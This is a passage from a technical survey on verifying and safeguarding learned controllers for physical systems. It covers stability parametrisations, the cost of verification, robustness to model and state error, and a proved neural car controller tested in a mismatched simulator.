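The approach has practical limits for robots. The energy in these models depends on momentum. Robots rarely measure momentum directly, and calculating it from speed requires the robot's inertia or a learned substitute. The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) adds that researchers have so far tested three-dimensional versions mainly on robots with few joints.

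### Reaching every stabilising controller

Monotone and passive controllers are only some of the controllers that stabilise a plant. Ferrari-Trecate and Furieri want to search over all stabilising controllers. For a plant that is already stable, they let the controller react to the disturbance instead of the state.

Suppose a plant follows x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + u_{t−1} + w_t, where w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. With ordinary feedback u = kx, the plant is unstable if k is above 0.5 or below −1.5, so training has to avoid these values. The alternative is to use the plant model to calculate the disturbance,

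w_t = x_t − 0.5x_{t−1} − u_{t−1},

and send u_t = aw_t + bw_{t−1}. After a single gust, the command is zero from the third step onwards, and x then halves at every step. This is true for any a and b, so training can choose them freely. With a = −0.5 and b = 0, the controller cancels the gust within one step.

Any stable operator can replace the weighted sum. An operator is stable if it turns every disturbance that dies out into a command that dies out. Every stabilising controller can be built this way, because it already responds to such disturbances with commands that die out, and so defines a stable operator that reproduces it. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, prove this for nonlinear plants and use recurrent networks that are stable for any weights as the operator. An unstable plant first needs a simpler controller that stabilises it.

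"Every" includes operators of any complexity, and a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. The calculation of w must also be accurate. If the real plant responds to commands 20 per cent more strongly than the model, the calculated disturbance contains part of the controller's own command. This error makes the example with b = 0 unstable for any a above 5.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) starts from a given controller, rather than a given plant, and describes all the plants that the controller stabilises. Engineers who learn a plant model from a system that already runs stably can use this description to rule out models that its controller would not stabilise.

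### What a guarantee of stability leaves out

A stable plant can still violate its constraints before it settles. In the last example, a = 100 is permitted, and a gust of size 1 then pushes x above 100 before x dies away. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds limits on states and inputs to this kind of controller. The form still guarantees stability, but meeting the limits depends on the training algorithm converging, which the paper does not prove. Yuan and colleagues also leave limits on transient voltage to future work.

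Actuator limits can invalidate a stability proof when controllers share measurements. Suppose two inverters both set their output to −(v₁ + v₂), which satisfies the collective condition. If the second reaches its limit, its output no longer changes. If v₁ then rises by 1 and v₂ falls by 2, the first inverter raises its output by 1, and the sum in the collective condition becomes positive, which violates it. The grid may still be stable, but the proof no longer applies. Yuan and colleagues limit the outputs in their simulations and acknowledge that their theory omits this step. For a linear voltage controller, *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) derives a new bound on the voltage deviation that accounts for such limits.

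Delay causes a similar problem. The term −ωu(ω) removes energy because the controller reacts to the present frequency. If its measurement is half an oscillation old, the command has the wrong sign and adds energy. Yuan and colleagues reply that their system is input-to-state stable, meaning bounded errors, including those from communication delays, cause only bounded deviations. Even so, the voltages may keep fluctuating instead of settling.

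The guarantee for any weights also assumes that the weights stay fixed while the plant runs. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) points out that switching from one stabilising controller to another can itself make the plant unstable. The paper derives limits on how strongly the controllers may amplify signals and uses them to determine when an update is safe. The single generator is an exception, because its energy E does not depend on the controller. Engineers could replace one curve with another at any time, as long as both obey the sign rule.

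The best controller may lie outside the class. In the San Diego data, the optimal command at a bus did not fall steadily as its voltage rose, because it also depended on conditions elsewhere. Even with full communication, the learned controllers cost 53 per cent more than optimal power flow. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gap to the monotone condition and the missing data from buses without controllers, but do not separate the two effects.

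Controllers that react only to disturbances lack direct feedback from the state, which ordinary reinforcement learning relies on. *MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) enlarges this class by splitting the command into a magnitude and a direction. A stable operator sets the magnitude, so the command dies out when it should, while an unrestricted network chooses the direction from the current state. If the plant is stable by itself, the plant with this controller is stable too. In the paper's numerical experiments, these controllers matched ordinary neural networks, including in situations that did not occur in training.

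## Whether physical structure makes verification cheaper

Researchers disagree about how to keep verification manageable as plants and networks grow. Some exploit structure in the equations of motion, such as parts that hardly affect each other or inputs that enter linearly. Li and colleagues, who develop the verifier α,β-CROWN, object that such methods depend on assumptions about the plant or the certificate and are hard to transfer to other problems. They prefer a general tool that accepts any function built from basic operations, including a learned plant model. With such a tool, switching from a stability proof to a safety proof usually means changing a few lines of code.

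No known verification method is fast on every problem, whether or not it uses physical structure. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) notes that deciding whether a plant is stable under a network with even a single neuron is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.

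On a grid with 100 points per axis, each additional state variable multiplies the work of verification by 100. A solver that runs a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about 1.5 more variables in the same time, while a physical argument that removes one variable cuts the work by a factor of 100 on any computer. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can do better than a grid because it subdivides only the regions where it cannot yet decide whether the property holds, but there may be many such regions.

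### Splitting a plant into parts

Suppose two vehicles drive in separate areas, each with three state variables for its position and heading. With 100 points per axis, two separate grids have 2 × 10⁶ points in total and need 8 megabytes, while a joint grid has 10¹² points and needs 4 terabytes.

The split loses nothing if each vehicle has its own input, its own disturbances and its own constraint. The joint margin is the smaller of the two separate margins, and neither vehicle's commands affect the other's. The joint reachability value is therefore

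V(x₁, x₂) = min{ V₁(x₁), V₂(x₂) }.

If both parts share an input, this formula can give a value that is too high. For the car between a wall and a lorry, both separate values can be positive even though the car cannot brake and accelerate at once. Combining them could then classify a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable.

Physical coupling makes the split conservative instead, if the designer treats it as a disturbance. Suppose a spring connects two identical cars, each with brakes that provide 5 m/s². When each car is analysed separately, the spring's worst-case force subtracts from the braking, as the downhill slope did in the reachability example. If the spring can accelerate a car by up to 4 m/s², the calculated stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 metres to 200. If it can reach 5 m/s², the analysis cannot show that the car stops at all. Yet the spring pushes one car exactly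 as hard as it pulls the other, so the pair's average deceleration under full braking is always 5 m/s², a fact that the separate analysis does not use.

The bound on the spring force also needs a proof, because the force depends on where both cars are, which in turn depends on the force. Small-gain conditions can resolve this circularity. Suppose part A's deviation is at most 1 plus half of part B's, and B's is at most half of A's. Then A's deviation is at most 1 plus a quarter of itself, which limits it to 4/3. The argument works only if the product of the two factors, here 0.25, is below 1. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) cites several earlier results that combine safety certificates for separate parts in this way.

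Two vehicles that must avoid each other share a constraint, so the verification problem can't simply be split by vehicle. The equations may still have a symmetry, though. If only the vehicles' relative position and heading matter, three state variables are enough to describe them, instead of six. This is why Air3D, an aircraft problem used to test reachability solvers, has three state variables.

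A learned controller can couple the two vehicles again. If one network takes all six variables as input and commands both vehicles, a proof about that network has to cover a six-dimensional set of inputs. A safety filter avoids this problem because the separate safe sets depend only on the vehicles, and the filter can look up each one at run time.

### Leaving out the fast variables

Di Gregorio and colleagues study plants with a slow part x and a fast part z:

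dx/dt = f(x, z, u) and ε dz/dt = g(z, x, u).

The smaller ε is, the faster z moves. The designer assumes z reaches its equilibrium instantly, which leaves a smaller model in x alone, and finds a barrier function h for that model. In the main example, a robot arm with two joints, the slow variables are two angles and two speeds, and the fast ones are two motor currents. Dropping the currents would shrink a grid from 10¹² points to 10⁸.

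Their theorem states when the result carries over to the full plant. The safety constraint may involve only the slow variables. For every fixed x and u, the fast part must converge exponentially to its equilibrium. The controller must also satisfy the barrier condition on the smaller model with a margin η to spare:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + η.

If ε is small enough, a set of states of the full plant is then forward invariant. This set limits how far z may start from its equilibrium, and it grows as ε shrinks.

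Di Gregorio and colleagues simulated the arm swinging through half a turn among five obstacles, using ten values of motor inductance that correspond to electrical response times of roughly 2 to 58 milliseconds. The arm satisfied all its constraints with fast motors but violated them with the slowest ones, although the controller and its proof for the smaller model were the same. An engineer therefore has to know how fast a part of the system responds before leaving it out of the model.

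The fast part can also be a computation. In another simulation, the safety filter for a six-joint robot kept improving its current answer to an optimisation problem while the robot moved, instead of solving the problem completely at each instant. In the theory, this algorithm is the fast part.

### Bounding a box with two trajectories

In a monotone system, if one starting state is at least as large as another in every variable, its trajectory stays at least as large at all later times. Two simulations, one from the lowest corner of a box of starting states and one from the highest, therefore bound every trajectory that starts in the box, however many state variables there are. With 12 variables, the box has 4,096 corners, but only those two need to be simulated.

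For smooth equations, the precondition is that raising one variable never lowers the rate of change of another. The fully braking car satisfies it if we measure its position p towards the wall, so that p rises as the distance d falls. Suppose the car starts between 45 and 50 metres from the wall at 18 to 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s². In the worst case, it starts 45 metres away at 20 m/s and stops 5 metres from the wall. In the best case, it starts 50 metres away at 18 m/s and stops 17.6 metres from the wall. From any other starting point in these ranges, it stops somewhere between the two.

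Feedback usually destroys this property. A sensible controller brakes harder as the car approaches the wall, so a larger p lowers the rate of change of v, while a larger v raises the rate of change of p. Reversing the sign of either variable does not help, because the two effects still have opposite signs. The same is true of a pendulum or any other system with a restoring force.

A designer can still bound the increasing and decreasing influences separately. This still takes little computation, since it needs only one simulation of a system with twice as many variables, but the bounds are looser and can widen quickly. The exact version of the method therefore suits fixed manoeuvres, such as a full stop in a Simplex system, better than it suits a network that reacts to the state.

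### Reducing the search over inputs

To show that a set is controlled invariant, a verifier has to find a suitable input for every state. With control-affine dynamics, it only has to consider the corners of the input limits. If each input has its own limits, the sign of its coefficient in the barrier condition determines which limit is best. A plant with six inputs then needs six sign checks at each state, while trying 100 values of each input would mean testing 10¹² combinations.

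Some models become control-affine after a change of variable. A car's heading, for example, changes in proportion to the tangent of the steering angle, so a designer can treat the tangent as the input. However, control-affine structure does not reduce the computation needed to verify a finished network, because the network already determines the input for every state.

The rule about limits can also fail for a controller that acts in discrete steps, because an extreme command may carry the plant across the safe set and out the other side. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reduces the search to finitely many cases in a different way. Its plant model is the sum of a known part and a neural network that learns the remainder. For each box of states, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the next state that are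 linear in the input.

Suppose a system in state x moves to 1.5x + u, where the input u lies between −2 and 2, and the candidate set runs from −0.6 to 0.6. From the box of states between 0.4 and 0.6, the next state lies between 0.6 + u and 0.9 + u. As u varies, this interval can enter or leave the candidate set only when one of its ends crosses −0.6 or 0.6, which happens at u = −1.5, −1.2, −0.3 and 0. These four values divide the inputs into five ranges, and one test per range is enough. The extreme inputs, −2 and 2, both fail, but u = −0.75 succeeds because the next state then lies between −0.15 and 0.15.

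With several inputs, the crossing points become lines or planes that cut the input space into regions. The program tests one input per region, splits boxes that fail, discards those too small to split, and repeats until it finds no more to discard. The remaining boxes form a controlled invariant set for the plant model, whatever the resolution. A second procedure finds states outside the largest such set.

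The plant does not have to be control-affine. Ye and colleagues construct the linear bounds using a Taylor expansion for the known equations and, for the network, the same kind of linear relaxation that α,β-CROWN uses. This general-purpose bounding method supplies the structure that a non-affine plant lacks. The known equations only need to have bounded second derivatives.

The tests covered two plants, each with two state variables. In the first, a two-metre-wide car had to stay in a 3.5-metre lane at 6 m/s. A small network replaced the equations of motion entirely, so the experiment did not test combining known equations with a learned remainder. At the finest resolution, 1,024 cells per axis, the computation took 3.81 seconds for steering angles of up to 5 degrees and 0.86 seconds for up to 10 degrees.

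The second plant moved through a turbulent flow modeled by a trained network with three layers of 256 neurons. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 cells per axis multiplied the number of cells by 16 and the run time by 26, from 79.5 to 2,056 seconds. The run time grew faster than the number of cells probably in part because finer boxes also cut the input space into more regions. The finite test removes the infinite search over inputs, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

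### Polynomial plants and sums of squares

If the plant's equations are polynomial, a proof can cover all states without dividing them into boxes. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, take the plant

dx/dt = −x + y and dy/dt = −x − y³,

with V = x² + y². The terms with xy cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −2x² − 2y⁴. V therefore falls everywhere except at the origin, and this single line proves stability for infinitely many states. For larger problems, a computer searches for the squares with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that solvers handle reliably at moderate sizes.

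A network made of ReLUs fits into this framework exactly. The equation y = max(0, z) is equivalent to three polynomial conditions:

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0.

Smooth functions such as tanh do not satisfy any polynomial equation, so the verifier has to enclose them in a larger set. Detailleur and colleagues propose two new activation functions that resemble common smooth ones and have exact polynomial descriptions. The plant's own equations can cause the same difficulty. A pendulum's equations, for example, contain a sine, which a designer must approximate or represent with extra variables.

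Each neuron adds a variable to the program, and a stability proof needs every variable twice, for the present step and the next. Detailleur and colleagues verified a network with two layers of five neurons, plus two neurons that limit the output. With two state variables and one command, this makes 15 variables per step, or 30 in total. If the polynomials have degree two, the matrix in the program has 31 rows. With all terms up to degree six, it would have 5,456, so the researchers used only some of the terms. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results in which the approach scaled to large networks, though scaling depends as much on the degree of the polynomials as on the number of neurons.

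The program proves only the inequalities it is given, which can be meaningless if chosen carelessly. Detailleur and colleagues give the example of a plant whose state doubles at every step. A standard local version of the program accepts V = (x² − 4)²/5 for states between −0.5 and 0.5. This function falls at every step, but only because it peaks at the origin and the state moves away from it. Earlier versions of the method therefore needed a second optimisation to check the result. The new versions add conditions that rule out such cases.

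### Certificates with a built-in shape

Li and colleagues' objection also applies to structure in the certificate. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) tested how much such structure helps by training six types of Lyapunov function on the same two plants.

The simplest of the six types was a fixed quadratic function, so only the controller needed training. An unrestricted network had to be trained to be positive away from the resting point. Three others were positive by construction because they added a small term in the squares or absolute values of the state to a network's output. Two of these used a convex network, and one used an ordinary network. The sixth type, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), always lies between two quadratic functions, here 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖². For every type except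 the unrestricted network, the only inequality left to verify is that the function falls at each step.

The controlled systems were an inverted pendulum and a car that follows a circular path. Each controller was a network with 177 parameters. The verifier combined α,β-CROWN's bounds on the equations of motion with mixed-integer programming for the networks. After certifying the training region, it extended the proof outwards without retraining until a check failed. The table gives averages over five runs. "Area" is the area of the certified set of starting states, and the extension time covers only verification.

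| Certificate | Pendulum: area in training region | Pendulum: area after extension | Pendulum: extension time | Path: area in training region | Path: area after extension | Path: extension time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 137 s | 13.6 | 24.2 | 22 s |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 120 s | 12.1 | 55.8 | 35 s |
| Convex network, absolute values | 50 | 256 | 109 s | 8.7 | 13.0 | 14 s |
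| Unrestricted network | 40 | 194 | 115 s | 9.8 | 16.0 | 15 s |
| Convex network, squares | 34 | 212 | 135 s | 9.3 | 16.2 | 16 s |
| Ordinary network, absolute values | 25 | 112 | 88 s | 7.4 | 8.6 | 10 s |

The ordinary network with absolute values had the smallest areas on both plants, so being positive by construction did not help by itself. The PLNet certified the largest area in both training regions, and on the pendulum it always passed the first check, while the unrestricted network needed 5.4 rounds on average. But the quadratic function was the fastest overall, taking 159 seconds on the pendulum and 73 on the path, including training, compared with 259 and 156 for the PLNet. After extension, the quadratic function also certified more than twice the PLNet's area on the path.

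A further test on single runs suggests that a rounder shape helps. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli brought the PLNet's two bowl-shaped bounds closer together, the certified area on the pendulum rose to 1,511, compared with 232 at the widest gap. They warn that bounds that are too tight can make training fail.

The pendulum was easy to stabilise because its motor could deliver 6 newton-metres, about eight times the maximum torque from gravity. The physics mattered more in training. Joint training from random weights often failed to converge, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first trained each network to imitate a linear controller they had calculated from the pendulum's linearised equations.

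### What physics contributes to the cruise-control proof

In the cruise control that Teuber and colleagues verified, physical structure saves time rather than state variables. Tools that follow the network and the car together enclose the reachable states at each step, and the errors accumulate. If a tool's bounds on the relative speed are 1 m/s apart, and it does not track how later commands correct that speed, its bounds on the gap move apart by 1 metre every second. After a minute they are 60 metres apart, and the tool can no longer rule out a crash.

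According to Teuber and colleagues, such errors prevented the leading tools of this kind from giving any guarantee for unlimited time. The comparison favours their method, since the other tools are mainly designed for proofs over a fixed period. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, also includes a neural cruise control task, but it covers only a few seconds.

The braking rule is the physical part of the proof, and it determines how long the guarantee lasts. A faster solver cannot replace it, because following the car for longer always takes more steps. Physical knowledge is of little use in the remaining step, which is checking the network against the rule. If both are made of polynomial pieces, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether the network obeys the rule, but the worst-case time still doubles with each ReLU, so the solver's speed limits how large the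 network can be.

There is less evidence for larger plants. The experiments by Ye, by Detailleur and by Ledesma Martin and their colleagues show that the methods work, but all used plants with two state variables, where even an ordinary grid takes little computation. The claim that the methods greatly reduce computation on plants with six or twelve variables still rests mainly on counts like the one for the two vehicles.

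## What happens when the plant model is wrong

Suppose the braking car's model uses b = 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 3. At 20 m/s and 45 metres from the wall, the car is inside the computed safe set with 5 metres to spare. The proof that this set is safe is valid, but it assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If the car brakes fully from 45 metres, it hits the wall at about 11.4 m/s (√(20² − 2·3·45)). A least restrictive filter waits until the 40-metre mark to brake, so the car hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s.

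Some guarantees depend less on the model than others. The sign rule for a single generator holds for any inertia and damping, whereas a stopping distance depends directly on b. Wabersich and colleagues count deriving, fitting and checking an accurate model among the most time-consuming tasks in designing a safety-critical controller.

### Where the errors come from

According to the model, a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 40 metres from the wall. The table shows how much further back it would have to start.

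| Source of error | Example | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5 | 26.7 metres |
| Missing dynamics | Braking force builds up gradually, with a time constant of 0.3 seconds | About 6 metres |
| Disturbance | A slope accelerates the car by 1 m/s² | 10 metres |
| Sampling and delay | The command takes effect 0.2 seconds late | 4 metres |
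| Error in the estimated state | The speedometer shows 20 m/s at a true speed of 21 | 4.1 metres |

The errors can also compound. On the slope, the worn brakes slow the car at only 2 m/s², so it needs 100 metres to stop, 60 metres more than the model predicts. The two errors would add less than 37 metres in total if they occurred separately.

Measuring b more carefully corrects only the first error. Modeling a gradual build-up of force requires another equation, and a wrong speed reading causes problems even if the plant model is perfect.

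### Designing for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to design for the weakest brakes the car might have. With b = 3, the safe set becomes d ≥ v²/6. The highest safe speed at 45 metres falls from 21.2 to 16.4 m/s, and on a graph of speed against distance the safe set loses about 23 per cent of its area.

A safety guarantee based on an assumed bound on model error holds only if the real error never exceeds that bound. If the bound allows for total brake failure, the only safe state left is a standing car. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the dilemma for learning controllers. Wide bounds leave the controller little room to learn, while narrow ones may not cover what the plant really does.

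### Input-to-state safety

A designer can instead accept that the plant may leave the safe set, and limit how far. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, treat the difference between the commanded and the delivered input as a disturbance w of size at most δ:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + w).

The plant is input-to-state safe if it always stays in a somewhat larger set, which grows with δ and equals the original safe set when δ is zero. To achieve this, the barrier filter has to satisfy a stricter inequality:

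L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε,

where ε is a positive constant. The left side is the rate of change of h without the disturbance. With a = ‖L_g h‖, the disturbance can lower this rate by at most aδ. The expression a²/ε − aδ is smallest at a = εδ/2, where it equals −εδ²/4. The true rate is therefore at least −αh − εδ²/4, and a plant that starts in the safe set always satisfies

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

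Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation. A smaller ε reduces it but makes the filter brake harder.

This works only while the actuators are below their limits, so it fails when worn brakes are already at full force. Returning to the safe set from outside has the same limitation.

### A heavy truck that braked late

Alan and colleagues tested the method on a full-size truck without a trailer. A hand-designed cruise controller drove the truck behind a vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s. To make the runs repeatable, the researchers streamed the lead vehicle's motion to the truck from a recording. The barrier h was the gap between the vehicles minus a minimum distance that depended on both speeds and was 2 metres when both vehicles stood still.

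The ordinary barrier filter kept the minimum distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck. The truck responded to commands with a delay, and its acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 m/s². When the researchers added this recorded difference to their simulation, the filter failed there in the same way.

They then set δ to 4.5 m/s² and tested nine versions of the robust filter, with three runs each. In some versions, they replaced the constant ε with ε₀e^(λh), which makes the filter more cautious as h shrinks. The table shows five of the nine.

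| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lower limit on h | Smallest h measured | Increase in normal following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

Five of the nine versions kept the minimum distance in every run, but the guarantees were much weaker. A guarantee that h stays above −202.5 metres is useless for a truck that normally drives about 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Varying ε raised this limit to a few metres below zero, but even −3.8 metres does not rule out a collision, since two stationary vehicles touch at h = −2. The version with the best guarantee also had the largest measured violation.

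The evidence that the truck keeps its distance therefore comes mainly from the test runs. The estimate of δ comes from the same braking manoeuvre, so a trailer or a wet road could require a different value.

### Learning the error from data

Engineers can also measure the residual, the difference between the plant's actual acceleration and the model's prediction, and fit a function to it. A Gaussian process treats the residual as a random smooth function. It computes an expected value and a standard deviation for every state, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data.

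Suppose test stops suggest that the brakes deliver 1.2 m/s² less deceleration than the model predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The 95 per cent interval for this shortfall extends to about 1.8 m/s², so the designer would plan with a deceleration of b = 3.2 m/s² and a stopping distance of about 62 metres from 20 m/s. If further tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 m/s², the stopping distance falls to about 55 metres.

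A Gaussian process gives a reliable interval for the residual only if the true residual is about as smooth as the process assumes. A patch of ice between two dry test sites breaks that assumption. The interval has a 95 per cent chance of being right at each state separately, so the chance that it is right at every state the car passes through is lower. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, 2017) used a Gaussian process to enlarge a quadrotor's certified region step by step in simulation. A neural network can fit more complicated residuals, but an ordinary one gives no interval, so engineers have to bound its error separately.

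Conformal prediction provides such a bound. Engineers record the model's error in 99 stops that they did not use to fit it and sort the errors by size. The probability that the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest is at least 95 per cent. The method does not assume smoothness, but it requires the next stop to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Changing the controller can be enough to violate this requirement, because the new controller may drive the plant into states that the old one avoided.

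With online adaptation, the system updates its estimate while the plant runs. An adaptive barrier filter can keep a range of values for b that fit all measurements so far and enforce the barrier inequality for the lowest value in that range. As the range narrows, the filter becomes less cautious. This works if b stays constant and can be identified from the data. If the brakes overheat on a long descent, b may fall below the range. Gentle braking also provides little information about how hard the tyres can grip.

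### A quadrotor that checked its own model

In a 2017 study, Fisac and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach quadrotors to follow a height profile. A reachability filter had to keep them between the floor and 2.8 metres. The plant model included only height and vertical speed, with a residual acceleration term to represent all other effects.

In the first flight, the learned controller's weights all started at zero, so the quadrotor fell. The filter, which assumed a residual of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust in time. After about a minute, the controller roughly followed the profile.

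In the second flight, a Gaussian process replaced the fixed bound. With only ten seconds of data, it gave a bound that was too narrow and a safe set that was too large. An additional check computes the probability, given all measurements so far, that the residual at the present state lies within the assumed bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over, even in the middle of the safe set. This check kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a new model, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size.

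For the third flight, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan whose airflow was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check it climbed and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

The check relies on a safe command computed from the same model that has just proved wrong. That probably worked here because climbing took the quadrotor away from the fan. The guarantee also covers only the current state, where it gives a probability that the computed margin does not fall. Fisac and colleagues describe a stronger version that covers whole trajectories, but the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 sample points at a time.

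### When the controller does not know the state

Suppose the car's sensors can be wrong by up to 2 metres in distance and 1 m/s in speed. If they show 20 m/s, the true speed may be 21 m/s, which requires 44.1 metres to stop, and the wall may be 2 metres closer than it seems. The car therefore has to brake when the sensors show 46.1 metres to the wall.

Measurement-robust barrier functions, introduced in 2021, extend this idea by requiring a command that is safe for every state consistent with the measurement. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) point out in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that such a function may not exist if the errors are too large. With a lorry close behind, for example, some possible states may require braking and others acceleration. Versions from 2025 do not need a fixed error bound in advance, and one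 adapts online.

Lin and colleagues verify a finished controller. They assume an opponent chooses the estimation error e within a known bound. When the true state is x, the controller π sends the command π(x + e). Reachability analysis then finds the states from which no sequence of errors within the bound leads to a failure. If the worst error is too hard to calculate, as it is for a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's commands over all possible estimates. The opponent may then choose any command within these bounds, which makes the result more cautious but keeps it valid.

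Lin and colleagues' first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting position if the estimation errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of those on a test set. When they widened the bound to cover 99.7 per cent, the proof failed with the original steering gains but succeeded with others.

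At ten images per second, a 20-second run would produce 200 images. If errors were independent, about half of such runs would contain an error outside the proved bound. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, because the proof allows for the worst error within the bound at every instant. The test images came from a flight simulator, so the percentage may not hold for a real camera.

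The second example is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s and estimates its position from camera images. While its headlights are off, the error bound grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. The rover can reset the error by switching the lights on, but this uses a lot of energy. The researchers calculated how long it could safely drive in the dark from each state and had it switch the lights on only when necessary. They also simulated 10,000 runs of a conventional controller from each state on a grid, with random errors. These runs missed many of the unsafe states that the reachability analysis found.

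### A proved car in a simulator with different rules

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses a challenge set for the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods. The challenge supplied a written specification of a self-driving car on a motorway, along with a simulator, highway-env, for training the car's neural network.

Their model in differential dynamic logic covers two cars in one lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any time within its physical limits. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, at irregular intervals. Its braking may also vary, but never falls below a deceleration b_min, while the other car can brake at up to b_max. If the controlled car is behind, the central condition is

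gap > v²/(2b_min) − v_o²/(2b_max),

where v is its speed, v_o is the other car's speed and the gap excludes the length of a car. With both cars at 20 m/s, b_min = 3 and b_max = 5, the gap has to exceed 26.7 metres. A further term covers the distance travelled before the next decision. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller that follows the full rule never causes a collision, however long the trip. They proved the case where the controlled car drives in front as well.

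The simulator did not match the specification, which says that the network's "brake" command always slows a moving car. In the networks supplied with the challenge, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed to match the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. A proof that the network chooses "brake" in time would not have shown that this car slows down.

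The researchers therefore switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network. The verification tool found almost 15,000 regions of inputs in which the new network broke the rule. Simulations that started in these regions produced 538 crashes in the default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

Prebet and colleagues blame the training, in which simulated cars rarely made emergency stops because they followed a model designed to explain traffic jams. The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, although the specification allows for less. It probably covered only a small part of the permitted starting states.

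For the second network, 80 per cent of the training runs started in states from which a crash could be avoided, and other cars braked hard much more often. The network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a car making an emergency stop. The verification tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and runs started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. Because the tool had picked out these starting points as dangerous, the counts do not give the probability of a crash in ordinary driving.

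Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof, because they happened even under full braking. There were 181 of these in default traffic and 40 behind a braking car. They were caused by the simulator's arithmetic, which treats speed as constant within each time step. With ten steps per second, a car that should stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres would take 41 in such a simulator. With smaller steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network remained.

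The researchers also tested the first network with two kinds of run-time protection: a monitor that replaced unsafe commands with a fallback, and a shield that selected the safe command the network ranked highest. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its weakest braking.

| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
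| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with monitor | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with shield | 0% | 16.47 |

The proved rule thus made a very poor controller safe in a simulation that satisfied its assumptions about braking.

### What a monitor of the assumptions can catch

The highway study shows that a proof about a model can mislead. The theorem was correct, but it applied to a car that behaved differently from the one in the default simulator. Prebet and colleagues concede that the simulator is not always at fault. They followed the written specification, but many real systems have no such document to settle whether the model or the simulator is right.

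The opposite conclusion is that the proof made the mismatch visible. The proof's explicit assumptions are a minimum braking force, a maximum reaction time, a speed limit and a bound on the other car's braking. Software can check each of these while the car drives. A network trained without a model depends on similar conditions, but nobody has written them down. But a monitor can check only the listed conditions, so it misses any hazard that the specification leaves out.

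Such a monitor must also warn early enough. When the car with worn brakes starts braking at 45 metres, a sensor can show almost immediately that it is slowing by 3 m/s² instead of 5. But the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, so the warning comes too late. A brief brake test at 100 metres would reveal the fault in time.

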